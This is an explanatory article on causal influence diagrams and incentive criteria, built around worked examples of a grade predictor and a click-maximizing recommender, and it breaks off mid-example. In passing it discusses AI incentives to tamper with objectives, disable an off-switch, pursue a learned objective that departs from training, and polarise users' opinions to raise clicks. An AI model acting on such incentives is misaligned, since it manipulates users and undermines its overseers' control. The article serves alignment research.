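# Causal incentive criteria for whether an agent optimizes what its principal cares about

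## Influence diagrams and the question they are asked to answer

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's decision, the quantity that measures how well the decision turned out, and the relevant facts of the environment. Its arrows show which of these influence which. Decision analysts drew an older kind of influence diagram to advise people on their choices. Since 2019, a group of AI safety researchers, many of them at DeepMind and Oxford, has used the causal kind to predict which parts of its surroundings a system has reason to respond to and which it has reason to change, given the objective its designer gave it and what it can see and affect. They call these reasons incentives.

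An agent is usually supposed to act on behalf of a principal, a person or group such as the company that runs a news feed or the student who uses a tutoring program. The principal wants to know whether the agent optimizes what she cares about, but she may have no practical way to inspect its workings. Incentive analysis tries to answer all or much of this question from the causal structure of the task instead.

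In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) argue that we can predict an agent's behaviour from its incentives without knowing how it works inside, if we assume it is smart enough to do what helps it. A chess player often has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen, and a pilot has an incentive to reach a safe altitude, whether the player or pilot is a person or a program. These predictions are imperfect and require knowledge of the environment, since a safe altitude is different for a helicopter and an aeroplane. In an introductory post on the Alignment Forum, Everitt, Fox and colleagues add that behaviour also depends on limits on computation, the choice of learning algorithm and the agent's interface with its environment.

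### A causal model with three nodes

Suppose a recommender system chooses which posts to show a user. The posts influence the user's opinion, and the opinion influences how much the user clicks. The posts also influence clicks directly, because some posts attract clicks whatever the user's opinion. The causal graph is posts → opinion → clicks, with another arrow directly from posts to clicks. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), an Oxford doctoral thesis, restates the framework's definitions in extended form and builds them up from this example.

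The arrows leave open how strong each influence is and which way it pushes. A structural causal model supplies that with functions. Write $D$ for the posts, $O$ for the opinion and $U$ for the clicks. Then

$O = f_O(D, E_O)$ and $U = f_U(D, O, E_U)$.

$E_O$ and $E_U$ are exogenous variables, which stand for everything the model leaves out, such as the user's temperament or a free evening. The functions are deterministic, so the posts and the exogenous values together determine the opinion and the clicks. All the randomness comes from the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another and whose probabilities are specified in the model. For now, we assume that $D$ also has a function, a fixed rule that picks the posts.

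An intervention sets a variable from outside the model. The intervention $do(D = d)$, where $d$ means apolitical posts, replaces the rule that normally picks the posts with the constant $d$. The functions $f_O$ and $f_U$ stay the same, so the opinion may change, and $O_d$ denotes the opinion the user would then hold. The effects of an intervention travel only forwards along the arrows. If a persuasive friend changes the user's opinion, the clicks may change, but the posts the system has already picked do not. A soft intervention replaces a variable's function with another function instead of a constant. An example would be a media literacy course that made the user's opinion less sensitive to posts.

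Interventions of this kind change everything downstream at once. Sometimes one wants to follow a single route. Suppose the system in fact shows political posts. How many clicks would it get if the user still saw those political posts, but held the opinion that apolitical posts would have produced? The calculation takes two passes, with the same exogenous values $\varepsilon$ in both. In the first pass one sets the posts to $d$ and computes the opinion, $o = O_d(\varepsilon)$. In the second pass one returns the posts to what they actually were, sets the opinion to $o$, and computes the clicks. The result is a nested counterfactual:

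$U_{O_d}(\varepsilon) = U_o(\varepsilon)$, where $o = O_d(\varepsilon)$.

In $U_{O_d}$, the alternative posts affect clicks only through the user's opinion, so the difference between $U_{O_d}$ and the actual clicks is the part of the influence that runs through opinion. No experiment can put one user in both situations at the same moment, and as Carey notes, experiments alone cannot recover such quantities without further assumptions. This is one reason the framework uses structural functions, although a table of conditional probabilities would be enough for simpler questions.

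### Decisions, utilities and policies

To describe a decision problem, we remove the fixed rule for picking posts, which was a placeholder, and mark $D$ as a decision and $U$ as a utility, meaning a quantity that the agent's choice should maximize. The result is a causal influence diagram (CID), a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are decisions (usually rectangles), utilities (usually diamonds) and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the value of that variable when it chooses. All other arrows show causal influence, and by convention no arrow leaves a utility node.

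In a causal influence diagram (CID), every arrow represents a causal relationship, including arrows between two facts of the environment that the agent cannot affect. Older influence diagrams only let one conclude that a decision causes what lies downstream of it.

In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues describe such a diagram as representing the agent's decisions and objectives, the causal relationships in the environment, and the limits on the agent's information. Their smallest example is a single step of a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. The agent sees a state $S_1$ and takes an action $A_1$. Both influence the next state $S_2$, which determines the reward $R_2$. The arrows show that the agent can adapt its action to $S_1$ but cannot change $S_1$, and that the action affects $S_2$, which the agent cannot know in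 advance.

A structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"), is a CID together with the functions and probabilities that the drawing omits. It consists of the exogenous variables $\mathbf{E}$ and their joint distribution $P$, the nodes $\mathbf{V}$, including the real-valued utility nodes $\mathbf{U}$, a list of the variables that the agent observes at each decision, and a set $\mathbf{F}$ with one function for every node except the decisions. $\mathbf{F}$ omits the functions for the decisions because the agent has to supply them.

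The agent supplies a policy, a rule $\pi$ that gives a decision for each possible observation. A policy may also depend on its own exogenous variable, $E_D$, so that it can randomise. In the three-node recommender, which observes nothing, a policy is a choice of posts or a lottery over posts. Adding $\pi$ turns the SCIM into an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and nested counterfactuals have the same meaning as before. Each policy yields an expected utility $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of the utility nodes. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. Because a model can have several optimal policies, the published definitions count a behaviour as an incentive only if it occurs under every optimal policy.

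Most of the theorems cover one decision by one agent. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, point out that this setting includes supervised learning, contextual bandits (one-off choices made in a given context) and the choice of an entire policy in a Markov decision process. When several decisions matter separately, one can hold all but one of them fixed or treat the whole plan as a single decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues see drawbacks in both. Holding the other policies fixed can mislead because they may adapt when the environment changes, and combining the decisions hides which of them an incentive belongs to.

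Influence diagrams come from decision analysis. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, analysts first used them in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of information collected by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, because there were too many scenarios for a conventional decision tree. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* dates the invention to the mid-1970s. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, a reprint of their older paper, start from the complaint that mathematical formalism is a poor way to communicate with people who have no training in it. Causal versions came later. Philip Dawid proposed what is now called the SCIM in 2002, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Daphne Koller and Brian Milch with the first synthesis of game theory and Judea Pearl's causal models.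 In 2019 Everitt, Ortega and colleagues applied the diagrams to the incentives of AI systems in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, and *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) used the same notation to compare proposals for safe general AI. The first definitions of incentives were too broad. Carey and colleagues objected in 2020 that they gave a chess program an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation even if the program had no way to cause it. *Agent Incentives*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2021, merged the 2019 and 2020 preprints and settled most of the current names. The observation and intervention incentives of the 2019 preprint are now called value of information and value of control. An extended version of *Agent Incentives* forms a chapter of Carey's 2024 thesis.

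### What the arrows can establish

Many questions about incentives depend on whether one variable carries information about another, given what the agent has already observed. D-separation is the rule for answering this from the graph. Everitt and colleagues explain it in their 2019 paper with a program that recommends a daily calorie intake to maximise a user's fitness, which depends on the intake and on the user's physical activity. The program cannot observe the activity. It receives a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance that depends on the step count and on nothing else about the user. The question is whether the estimate gives the program any information beyond the step count.

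Two variables, such as the estimate and fitness, are d-separated if every path between them is blocked. A path can follow arrows in either direction, but their directions determine which nodes block it. In a chain, A → B → C, or a fork, A ← B → C, information passes through B until someone observes B, after which A adds nothing about C. A collider, A → B ← C, instead blocks the path until someone observes B or something downstream of B. For example, a burglar and an earthquake can each set off an alarm. Learning of an earthquake ordinarily doesn't change the probability of a burglary, but once the alarm has sounded, it makes a burglary less likely.

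The program has access to the step count and its own recommendation. One path runs from the estimate back to the step count, back again to physical activity, and forward to fitness. The step count blocks this path because it is the middle of a chain and the program observes it. Another path runs from the estimate through the recommendation to fitness, and the recommendation blocks it for the same reason. The step count also blocks all the remaining paths, so the estimate is useless to a program that already has the step count. The step count itself has an open path to fitness, because that path runs through physical activity, which is the middle of a fork and which nobody observes.

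This argument holds regardless of how many steps it takes to make a person fit. If two variables are d-separated in a graph, they are independent in every model with that graph, whatever its functions and probabilities. If they are not d-separated, they are dependent in almost all models with that graph.

A graphical criterion for an incentive is a test that uses only the diagram. It is sound if, whenever it rules the incentive out, no model with that diagram has the incentive. It is complete if, whenever it fails to rule the incentive out, some model with that diagram has it. A criterion with both properties cannot be improved without looking at the model's functions. Completeness has to be proved separately for each kind of incentive. For example, an open path from an observation to the utility shows that the two can be dependent, but not that seeing the observation could raise the agent's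 expected utility. To prove that it could, *Agent Incentives* constructs a model in which it does.

The instrumental control incentive (ICI) matters most for the question about principals. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) treats it as a formal version of an instrumental goal. The graphical criterion for an ICI is a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility node. Another example from Everitt and colleagues is a question-answering system that is asked for next week's price of a stock and rewarded if its answer proves correct. People read the answer and trade on it, so there is a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. The system may therefore have an incentive to issue self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if investors trust its prediction that a company will go bankrupt, the prediction may cause the bankruptcy.

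Stuart Armstrong's remedy, the counterfactual oracle, is to toss a coin after each query. On heads, people read the answer and the system receives a fixed reward of zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system's reward depends on how the answer compares with the true price a week later. The diagram for heads has no arrow into the reward, and the diagram for tails has no arrow from the answer to the world. Neither contains the dangerous path from the answer through the world to the reward, so the system cannot have an incentive to influence the world through its answer, no matter how clever it is or how gullible the market. Results like this make the approach attractive because the proof doesn't depend on how the system computes its answers.

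The same example shows that the criterion establishes much less when it permits an incentive than when it rules one out. If heads and tails are drawn in a single diagram, with the coin as one more chance node, the path from answer to world to reward reappears, since people sometimes read the answer and the world sometimes affects the reward. The criterion now permits an ICI on the world. Yet the procedure has not changed, and with Armstrong's functions the incentive is still absent, because one of the two links along the path is inert whichever way the coin lands. An incentive that the criterion rules out is absent from every model with that diagram, but one has to look at the functions to tell whether a permitted incentive is present. Everitt, Fox and colleagues acknowledge a related limit when they discuss an agent's responses to its environment, where graphical analysis can only distinguish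 some incentive from none.

Even a proof that an incentive is absent is only as reliable as the diagram it is based on. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* gives the example of the Super Mario game environment, where a player can run arbitrary code by pressing the right sequence of buttons. A diagram of the game with no arrow from the player's moves to the scoring program would be wrong, and applying a criterion to it would give false reassurance. Doing without a causal model does not avoid the problem. The paper cites a 2019 result by Miller and colleagues that most kinds of incentive cannot be inferred without causal assumptions.

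### The incentive test

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it starts from a given causal graph and derives what the agent has an incentive to do. Judging whether those incentives are good also requires an account of alignment.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) distinguish several notions of alignment in *Alignment of Language Agents*. An agent has behaviour alignment if it does what a human wants. It has intent alignment if it tries to do so, even if it makes honest mistakes. The paper also describes the problem of aligning incentives, which it defines as secondary objectives to learn about or influence some part of the environment in pursuit of a primary objective. Its examples of what aligned incentives should exclude are tampering with the objective and disabling an off-switch. Kenton and colleagues considered this notion better placed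 than intent because graphical criteria had already partly formalized it, but they did not say which incentives an agent must have or lack to count as aligned.

Published definitions contain enough to build a candidate. Take a SCIM $M$ that describes the agent's task, and draw the principal's utility into the same graph as a node $U_P$. This may be the agent's own utility node or a different one. Let $\mathrm{ICI}(M)$ be the set of nodes on which the agent has an instrumental control incentive, and let $\mathrm{Val}(U_P)$ be the set of nodes that the principal values. The agent passes the incentive test if

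$\mathrm{ICI}(M) \subseteq \mathrm{Val}(U_P)$.

In words, the agent has reason to steer only those things that its principal cares about. No paper appears to state this condition as a definition of alignment. It combines the published notion of an ICI with the idea that an aligned agent's incentives should stay within what its principal values. Other formal work on principals and agents treats alignment differently. For example, *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) treats it as similarity between the agent's and principal's preferences over outcomes, regardless of the causal path by which the agent reaches them.

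The test needs a definition of "values", and there are two natural ones. Under the strict definition, the principal values only the nodes with an arrow into her utility, $U_P$. Under the loose definition, she values every node with a directed path to $U_P$. $U_P$ itself counts as valued under both.

In an example from Carey and colleagues, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision influences attendance, and both influence the students' test results, which the lecturer wants to maximize. The diagram permits an ICI on attendance and on test results, but not on student illness, which affects attendance but does not depend on the decision. To extend the example, suppose the lecturer works for a department whose utility depends directly only on test results. If the lecturer does have an ICI on attendance, he fails the strict test, because attendance is not an input to the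 department's utility, but passes the loose test, because attendance is upstream of the results.

The loose reading seems to give the sensible verdict for this lecturer, since a department that wants good results has little reason to object if he gets them by raising attendance. But under the same reading, an incentive to frighten students would also be acceptable if fear improved their marks. Under the strict reading, both incentives are objectionable. It is hard to see how anyone could distinguish the two cases from the arrows alone, since attendance and fear occupy the same position in the graph.

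If the decision makes any difference to expected utility, the agent's own utility node automatically has an ICI and so belongs to the set on the left. It should be included, because otherwise an agent whose decision fed directly into a score that nobody values would pass simply because there was no other node to check. Some diagrams, though, use the utility node merely to record a score, such as a reward signal that tracks how clean a room is. No principal values the record for its own sake, so the fair way to apply the test is to treat such a node as the quantity it scores.

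Because the criterion for ICIs is sound, one can sometimes pass an agent without knowing the functions. If every node on every directed path from the decision to the agent's utility belongs to $\mathrm{Val}(U_P)$, the agent passes in all models with that diagram. If any such node does not belong, the agent fails in some model with that diagram, because the criterion is also complete, but it may still pass in the actual one. A principal could therefore check the diagram first and examine the functions only for the nodes that remain in doubt.

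All of this assumes that the agent's utility function is known, which may be a strong assumption for a human institution. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues observe that an outsider may be unable to discover what objectives a university pursues when it admits students, whereas the people who train a machine learning system know what objective they train it on. Kenton and colleagues add that the objective need not exist as a physical part of the system, so long as treating the system as an optimizer of that objective predicts its behaviour well. They also describe how this prediction can fail when training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, with an objective that departs from the training objective once conditions differ from those of training. The principal would then have to draw the diagram with the learned objective as its utility node, and she might have to examine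 the agent's internals after all to find out what that objective is.

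## What a grade predictor has reason to respond to

Everitt and colleagues' *Agent Incentives* uses the running example of a university that wants to predict the grades its applicants would earn if it admitted them. The university trains a model and scores each prediction by how close it comes to the true grade. It would also like the model not to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender. The university knows the objective because it chose it, but it still has to find out which facts about an applicant an optimal predictor responds to.

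In the diagram, race influences which high school a student attends, the school influences the quality of her education, and her education influences her true grade. The model takes the student's high school and gender as inputs, so both have arrows into the predicted grade, which is the decision. The predicted grade and the true grade both have arrows into accuracy, which is the utility. Gender has no other arrows, and race influences grades only through the school. These are assumptions about a hypothetical cohort.

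Suppose there are two schools, each with half of the applicants. Students from the better school earn an average grade of 70 at university, and students from the other school earn an average of 60. There are also two racial groups of equal size, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second attend the better school. The utility is minus the squared error of the prediction, so the best prediction is the average grade given the model's inputs. An optimal model therefore predicts 70 for applicants from the better school and 60 for the rest. Its expected squared error is $v$, the variance of grades among students from the same school, which we assume is the same for both schools.

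### Which inputs are worth having

An observation is material if the agent does worse without it. Formally, let $\mathcal{V}^*(M)$ be the highest expected utility that any policy attains in the model $M$, and let $M_{X \not\to D}$ be the same model without the arrow from $X$ to the decision. Then $X$ is material if

$\mathcal{V}^*(M_{X \not\to D}) < \mathcal{V}^*(M)$.

Gender is immaterial here, since the error stays at $v$ without it. The school is material. A model that cannot see the school does best to predict 65 for everybody, which is 5 points away from the average of either school, so the expected squared error rises by

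$\tfrac{1}{2}(70-65)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(60-65)^2 = 25$.

This calculation needs the functions. If both schools averaged 65, the school would be immaterial although the diagram would look the same. The corresponding notion for a diagram alone is a requisite observation. An observation $X$ is nonrequisite if it is d-separated from every utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and the other observations, and otherwise it is requisite. In symbols, the condition for being nonrequisite is

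$\mathbf{U}^D \perp X \mid \mathbf{W} \cup \{D\}$,

where $\mathbf{W}$ is the set of the other observations and $\mathbf{U}^D$ the set of utility nodes that the decision can influence.

To test gender, we hold the prediction and the school fixed. One path runs from gender through the prediction to accuracy, and the prediction blocks it. A second path runs from gender to the prediction, back against the arrow to the school, and then through education and grade to accuracy. The prediction is a collider on this path, so holding it fixed opens the path there, but the school blocks it. Gender is therefore nonrequisite. To test the school, we hold the prediction and gender fixed. The path from the school through education and grade to accuracy contains neither of them, so it is open and the school is requisite.

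Work in the 1990s had already shown that a nonrequisite observation is never material. The converse, that every requisite observation is material in some model with the same diagram, took longer to prove. Nielsen and Jensen attempted a proof in 1999, but their criterion also held fixed the observation being tested. Everitt and colleagues point out that, taken literally, the high school would count as useless under this criterion, because holding the school fixed blocks its path to accuracy. They proved the converse for a single decision. For several decisions, Carey reports a complete criterion for diagrams in which an agent never forgets anything it still needs, and only partial results for other diagrams.

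Testing inputs for materiality one at a time can mislead when they overlap. Suppose the application form gives both the school's name and its official code. Neither is material, because the model can use the other, but removing both lowers the maximum expected utility by 25. Carey therefore defines materiality, and the incentives based on it, for sets of variables as well as single ones.

Value of information applies the test for materiality to variables the agent cannot observe. A variable that does not depend on the decision has value of information if it would be material once we added an arrow from it to the decision, and the value is the resulting gain in expected utility. Race has no value of information in this example, because adding it to a model that already has the school as an input leaves the error at $v$.

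### Responding without wanting to know

Everitt and colleagues first applied the diagrams to incentives in 2019. Their main tool for this kind of question was value of information, which they called observation incentive. They suggested that an observation incentive for an unobserved variable can mean that the agent partly infers the variable from what it does see, or finds a way to observe it that the designer did not foresee, as when a poker player peeks at an opponent's cards.

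Value of information is an unreliable guide to what an agent actually responds to. Carey and colleagues give the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are irreparably broken. The altitude has value of information because the pilot would fly better if he knew it, but he cannot respond to it because he has no sign of it. The opposite happens with the grade predictor. Knowing race would not improve its predictions, but they still depend on race, because race influences the school and the school determines the prediction.

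The response incentive captures this dependence. A policy responds to a variable $X$ if, for some values $\varepsilon$ of the exogenous variables, some intervention on $X$ changes the decision:

$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$.

$X$ has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

A diagram permits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to the decision. The minimal reduction is the diagram without the arrows into the decision from nonrequisite observations. In our example, we delete the arrow from gender to predicted grade and keep the one from high school. The path race → high school → predicted grade remains, so the diagram permits a response incentive on race. It does not permit one on gender, because no directed path from gender to predicted grade remains.

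We can use the numbers to check that the model has an incentive to respond to race. Each applicant has a hidden number $E_H$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Applicants in the first group attend the better school if their number is below 0.8, and those in the second group if it is below 0.2. An applicant from the first group whose number is 0.5 attends the better school, and the model predicts 70. If we intervene to put her in the second group, she attends the other school, and the model predicts 60. Switching groups raises or lowers the prediction by 10 for the 60% of applicants whose number lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The average prediction is 68 if we put everybody in the first group and 62 if we put everybody in the second. Intervening on gender changes no predictions.

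The 60% figure depends on the function we chose for attendance. Other functions give the same attendance rates in each group but have more applicants changing school, up to all of them. As with the nested counterfactuals in the previous section, no experiment could settle which function is right. The response incentive is present whichever function is used, since the two averages, 68 and 62, could not differ unless the prediction changed for somebody.

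### Why the criterion works

The first half of the proof shows that the criterion is sound. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from $X$ to the decision, then any optimal policy, in any model with this diagram, can be made to ignore the nonrequisite observations by feeding it one fixed value for them. For example, a grade predictor that looked at gender would now treat every applicant as a woman. This does not lower expected utility, because the nonrequisite observations carry no information about utility once we know the decision and the requisite observations. The modified policy is therefore still optimal, and no intervention on $X$ can change its decision. Since at least one optimal policy does not respond to $X$, there is no response incentive.

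The second half shows completeness by building, for any $X$ with a path to the decision in the minimal reduction, a model in which every optimal policy responds to $X$. In the model for race, race always takes the value 1, a hidden fair coin lands on −1 or 1, and the school equals race times the coin. Education and grade copy the school. The prediction can be −1, 0 or 1, and the utility is the grade times the prediction. An optimal predictor copies the school and so always matches the coin, for a utility of 1. Setting race to 0 makes the school 0 however the coin lands, so a prediction made from the school can no longer match the coin every time. The prediction must therefore change for at least one outcome of the coin.

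In other diagrams, the link between the requisite observation and the utility runs through colliders, so the construction uses several coins. The first observation shows the first coin, each further observation shows only whether two neighbouring coins agree, and the utility depends on whether the agent matches the last coin. The agent can work out the last coin by multiplying all its observations together, but not if an intervention on $X$ erases the first observation.

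These constructed models don't resemble a real university, and completeness doesn't require them to. Whether a particular university has the problem depends on its schools.

### Taking the school away

Based on the criterion, *Agent Incentives* proposes removing the high school from the model's inputs. This leaves no path from race to the prediction, so the response incentive is gone in every model with the new diagram. The table shows how this changes the predictions, and what happens if the model then gains access to race.

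| Inputs | Best predictions | Expected squared error | Response incentive on race | Value of information of race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school and gender | 70 or 60 | $v$ | Yes | 0 |
| Gender only | 65 | $v + 25$ | No | 9 |
| Gender and race | 68 or 62 | $v + 16$ | Yes | Already an input |

The redesign raises the squared error by 25. If grades within a school vary with a standard deviation of 10, so that $v = 100$, the typical error grows only from 10 points to about 11.2. But the model now predicts 65 for everyone, so it is useless for choosing between applicants. The university would need other inputs, and most of the obvious ones, such as school exam results, reflect the applicant's education, so they are also downstream of race. An input that improved the predictions without bringing the incentive back would have to reflect only causes of the grade that race does not influence.

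Removing the school also gives race a value of information it did not have before. A model given race could predict 68 for one group and 62 for the other, reducing its expected squared error by 9. Everitt and colleagues warn that a model can unintentionally gain access to this information through unforeseen correlations between race and its other inputs. If the form asks for a postcode and postcodes differ by race, the diagram is missing an arrow from race to the model's inputs, and the response incentive returns. A positive value of information is a useful early warning that this could happen.

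### Unfairness as an incentive

The university's wish not to treat applicants differently has a formal counterpart in counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017. Consider people who share the same observations $\mathbf{o}$ and the same value $a$ of a sensitive attribute $A$. A counterfactually fair policy $\pi$ makes each decision $d$ with the same probability as it would if their attribute had been $a'$ instead:

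$\Pr_\pi(D = d \mid \mathbf{o}, a) = \Pr_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathbf{o}, a)$.

This must hold for every decision, every alternative value $a'$, and every combination of $\mathbf{o}$ and $a$ that can occur. In our model, all applicants from the first group who attend the better school receive a prediction of 70. Had they belonged to the second group, only a quarter of them (those with hidden numbers below 0.2, out of all those below 0.8) would still have attended that school, and the others would have received a prediction of 60. The predictor is therefore counterfactually unfair with respect to race.

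Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. If there is no response incentive, some optimal policy never changes its decision when the attribute changes, and that policy is fair. For the other direction, the proof must show that if some optimal policy is fair, then some optimal policy never responds to the attribute. These may be different policies, because a fair policy can randomise. For example, if two predictions are equally good, a model might choose between them by tossing a coin, with heads giving one prediction for men and the other for women. Both genders face the same odds, so the policy is fair, but the prediction on any given toss depends on gender. The proof replaces the fair policy with one that always takes the first decision, in some fixed order, that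 the old policy might have taken in that situation. Because the old policy is fair, changing the attribute doesn't change which decisions it might take, so the new policy never responds to the attribute, and it is still optimal.

A response incentive is a narrower condition than the possibility of unfairness. Kusner and colleagues showed that a decision can be counterfactually unfair with respect to any attribute upstream of it, which in the original diagram includes both race and gender. A predictor could mark down every woman by 5 points, but this would add 25 to the squared error for each woman, so training for accuracy works against it. The same training produces the dependence on race. A university that finds its model biased by gender may therefore be able to fix it with better training, but the dependence on race will remain until the university changes the inputs or the objective.

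Not every response incentive on a sensitive attribute is clearly objectionable. In a well-known case, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants because women applied more often to competitive departments. Everitt and colleagues imagine two universities that both base admission on the applicant's choice of department. One wants the right number of students in each department, while the other wants fewer women and uses department as a proxy for gender. In both, gender influences the choice of department, which influences admission, so the criterion permits a response incentive on gender. Value of information distinguishes the two cases because only the second university still has a use for an applicant's gender once it knows the department.

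By that standard the grade predictor resembles the first university, because it uses the school to predict grades and not as a proxy for race. Carey reports Silvia Chiappa's argument that the Berkeley disparity was not unfair on the college's part, since applicants had freely chosen their departments. That defence seems weaker for schools, because few children choose where they live or which school they attend. A university might well decide not to pass that disadvantage on.

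A model might also widen a gap that already exists. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, call this introduced unfairness and measure it as the gap between two groups' average predictions minus the gap between their average true outcomes. The grade predictor introduces none, since both gaps are 6 points. Whether a model introduces unfairness can depend on its loss function. In one of their examples, 80% of men but only 20% of women applying for a job have a degree in maths, and the rest have one in statistics. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rate for men is only 1.2 percentage points higher than for women. A model trained with squared error reproduces this gap. A model that must answer pass or fail, and is scored by how often it is right, predicts that all the mathematicians will pass and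 all the statisticians will fail, which widens the gap to 60 percentage points.

Ashurst and colleagues show that, under squared error and similar losses, a model has an incentive to widen the gap only if it lacks the sensitive attribute and the attribute has value of information. The incentive disappears if the designer supplies the attribute as an input. Removing counterfactual unfairness requires the opposite, withholding every input through which the attribute could usefully influence the decision. In their second example, a preliminary music test underrates talented women, and a model that knows the applicant's gender can correct for this, but only by responding to gender. The designer therefore has to decide which kind of fairness she wants before she can use any criterion.

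Ashurst and colleagues also checked how often an incentive that a diagram permits is actually present. They generated 1,000 random models that met their criterion for arbitrary losses and another 1,000 that met the stricter criterion. The gap widened by more than 0.01 in 20% of the first group with right-or-wrong scoring, and in 16% of the second group with losses like squared error. Random models may not be typical of real ones, but the result is a reason not to assume that a permitted incentive is likely.

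### Responses a principal wants

Suppose that the university changes its marking scale in some years. The admissions office decides which scale applies, and its instruction reaches the model through a settings file. The university then scores the predictions against grades on that scale. The minimal reduction contains the path instruction → settings file → predicted grade, which has the same form as race → high school → predicted grade, so the same criterion permits a response incentive on the instruction. But the university wants this incentive, just as a principal wants her agent to respond to a shutdown instruction, where more is at stake. Deleting the settings file from the inputs would remove the response incentive on the instruction, just as deleting the school removed the one on race. The diagram can't show which deletion is an improvement, because that depends on what the university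 wants.

The incentive test from the previous section does not cover this, because it applies only to what an agent has reason to influence. The prediction influences only its own accuracy, which the university values, so the predictor passes on both the strict and the loose reading, whether or not the school is among its inputs. Extending the list of variables that the university values would not help, because its wish about race concerns how the prediction would have differed if the applicant's race had been different, not the value of any variable in the diagram.

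A principal with wishes of this kind would have to add two lists to the test, one of variables the agent must not respond to and one of variables it must respond to. A diagram can sometimes rule out response incentives on the variables in the first list, but it can never confirm them on the variables in the second. Even if the functions confirm a response incentive on an instruction, this doesn't show that the agent will follow it, because an agent that always did the opposite of what it was told would also count as responding.

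## Whether a recommender has reason to change its users' opinions

Unlike the grade predictor, which can affect only the accuracy of its own predictions, a recommender can also affect the people who read what it recommends. Carey and colleagues cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who fears that a system trained to maximize clicks will change its users to make their clicks easier to predict. The designers may only have wanted posts that suit each user, so they need to know whether the objective they chose also gives the system a reason to change users' opinions.

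### What an agent would like to control

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues approached questions of this kind with value of control. A variable $X$ has value of control if the agent could achieve more by deciding how $X$ behaves, in addition to making its usual decision:

$\mathcal{V}^*(M) < \max_{g} \mathcal{V}^*(M_g)$.

As before, $\mathcal{V}^*$ is the highest expected utility that any policy attains. $M_g$ is the model $M$ with the normal function for $X$ replaced by a function $g$ that the agent chooses. The function $g$ can use only $X$'s existing inputs. Carey gives the example of a player who earns 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin landed and 0 otherwise. Her expected utility is 0.5. If she could make the coin land heads every time, it would be 1, so the coin's value of control is the difference, 0.5.

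A diagram permits value of control for $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to a utility node. Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate this with Mr Jones, who wants green grass and decides whether to water it after reading the weather forecast. He might want to control the weather because it affects the grass. He might also want to control the forecast by making it more accurate, because a path runs from the forecast through his decision to the grass. He has no reason to control whether his newspaper arrives, because although he observes its arrival, the observation is nonrequisite and the minimal reduction omits the arrow from it to his decision.

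The soundness proof reuses the previous section's result that there is always an optimal policy that ignores the nonrequisite observations. Replacing the function for $X$ produces another model with the same diagram, so the result holds for the new model too. If the minimal reduction has no path from $X$ to utility, $X$ cannot affect utility under that policy, and the agent would do equally well with the old function. To prove completeness, suppose there is such a path. If it avoids the decision, we can build a model in which $X$ is 0 and each later variable on the path copies the one before it, so resetting $X$ to 1 raises utility by 1. If it runs through the decision, Everitt and colleagues adapt their coin model from the previous section. $X$ starts at 0, which erases an observation the agent needs, and controlling $X$ lets the agent restore it.

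Value of control ignores what the agent can bring about, which is why it applies to the resignation of a chess program's opponent. The same problem arises in a fuller diagram of the recommender in *Agent Incentives*, which includes the opinions the user held before she saw any posts. These original opinions influence her later opinions and clicks, so the diagram permits value of control for them, although the system cannot change them. A designer who used value of control to detect manipulation would find it almost everywhere.

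### What it has reason to control

The instrumental control incentive (ICI) counts only the influence that the agent's own decision can have. In the version by Carey and colleagues, who called it simply a control incentive, there is an ICI on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there are observations $\mathbf{o}$ that can occur and an alternative decision $d$ such that

$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{o}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{o}]$.

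The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects from following $\pi^*$ after observing $\mathbf{o}$. The left-hand side is a nested counterfactual in which the agent still makes the decision that $\pi^*$ prescribes, but $X$ takes the value $X_d$ it would have had under decision $d$. Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and another that affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy would change expected utility, there is an ICI on $X$.

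Suppose our recommender chooses between apolitical and political posts. Apolitical posts earn 4 clicks and don't change the user's opinion. Political posts would earn 3 clicks if her opinion stayed the same, but they polarise her, and a polarised user clicks on 3 more of them. We assume polarisation doesn't affect how often she clicks on apolitical posts. The table shows the clicks for every combination of posts and opinion.

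| | Opinion unmoved | Opinion polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical posts | 4 | 4 |
| Political posts | 3 | 6 |

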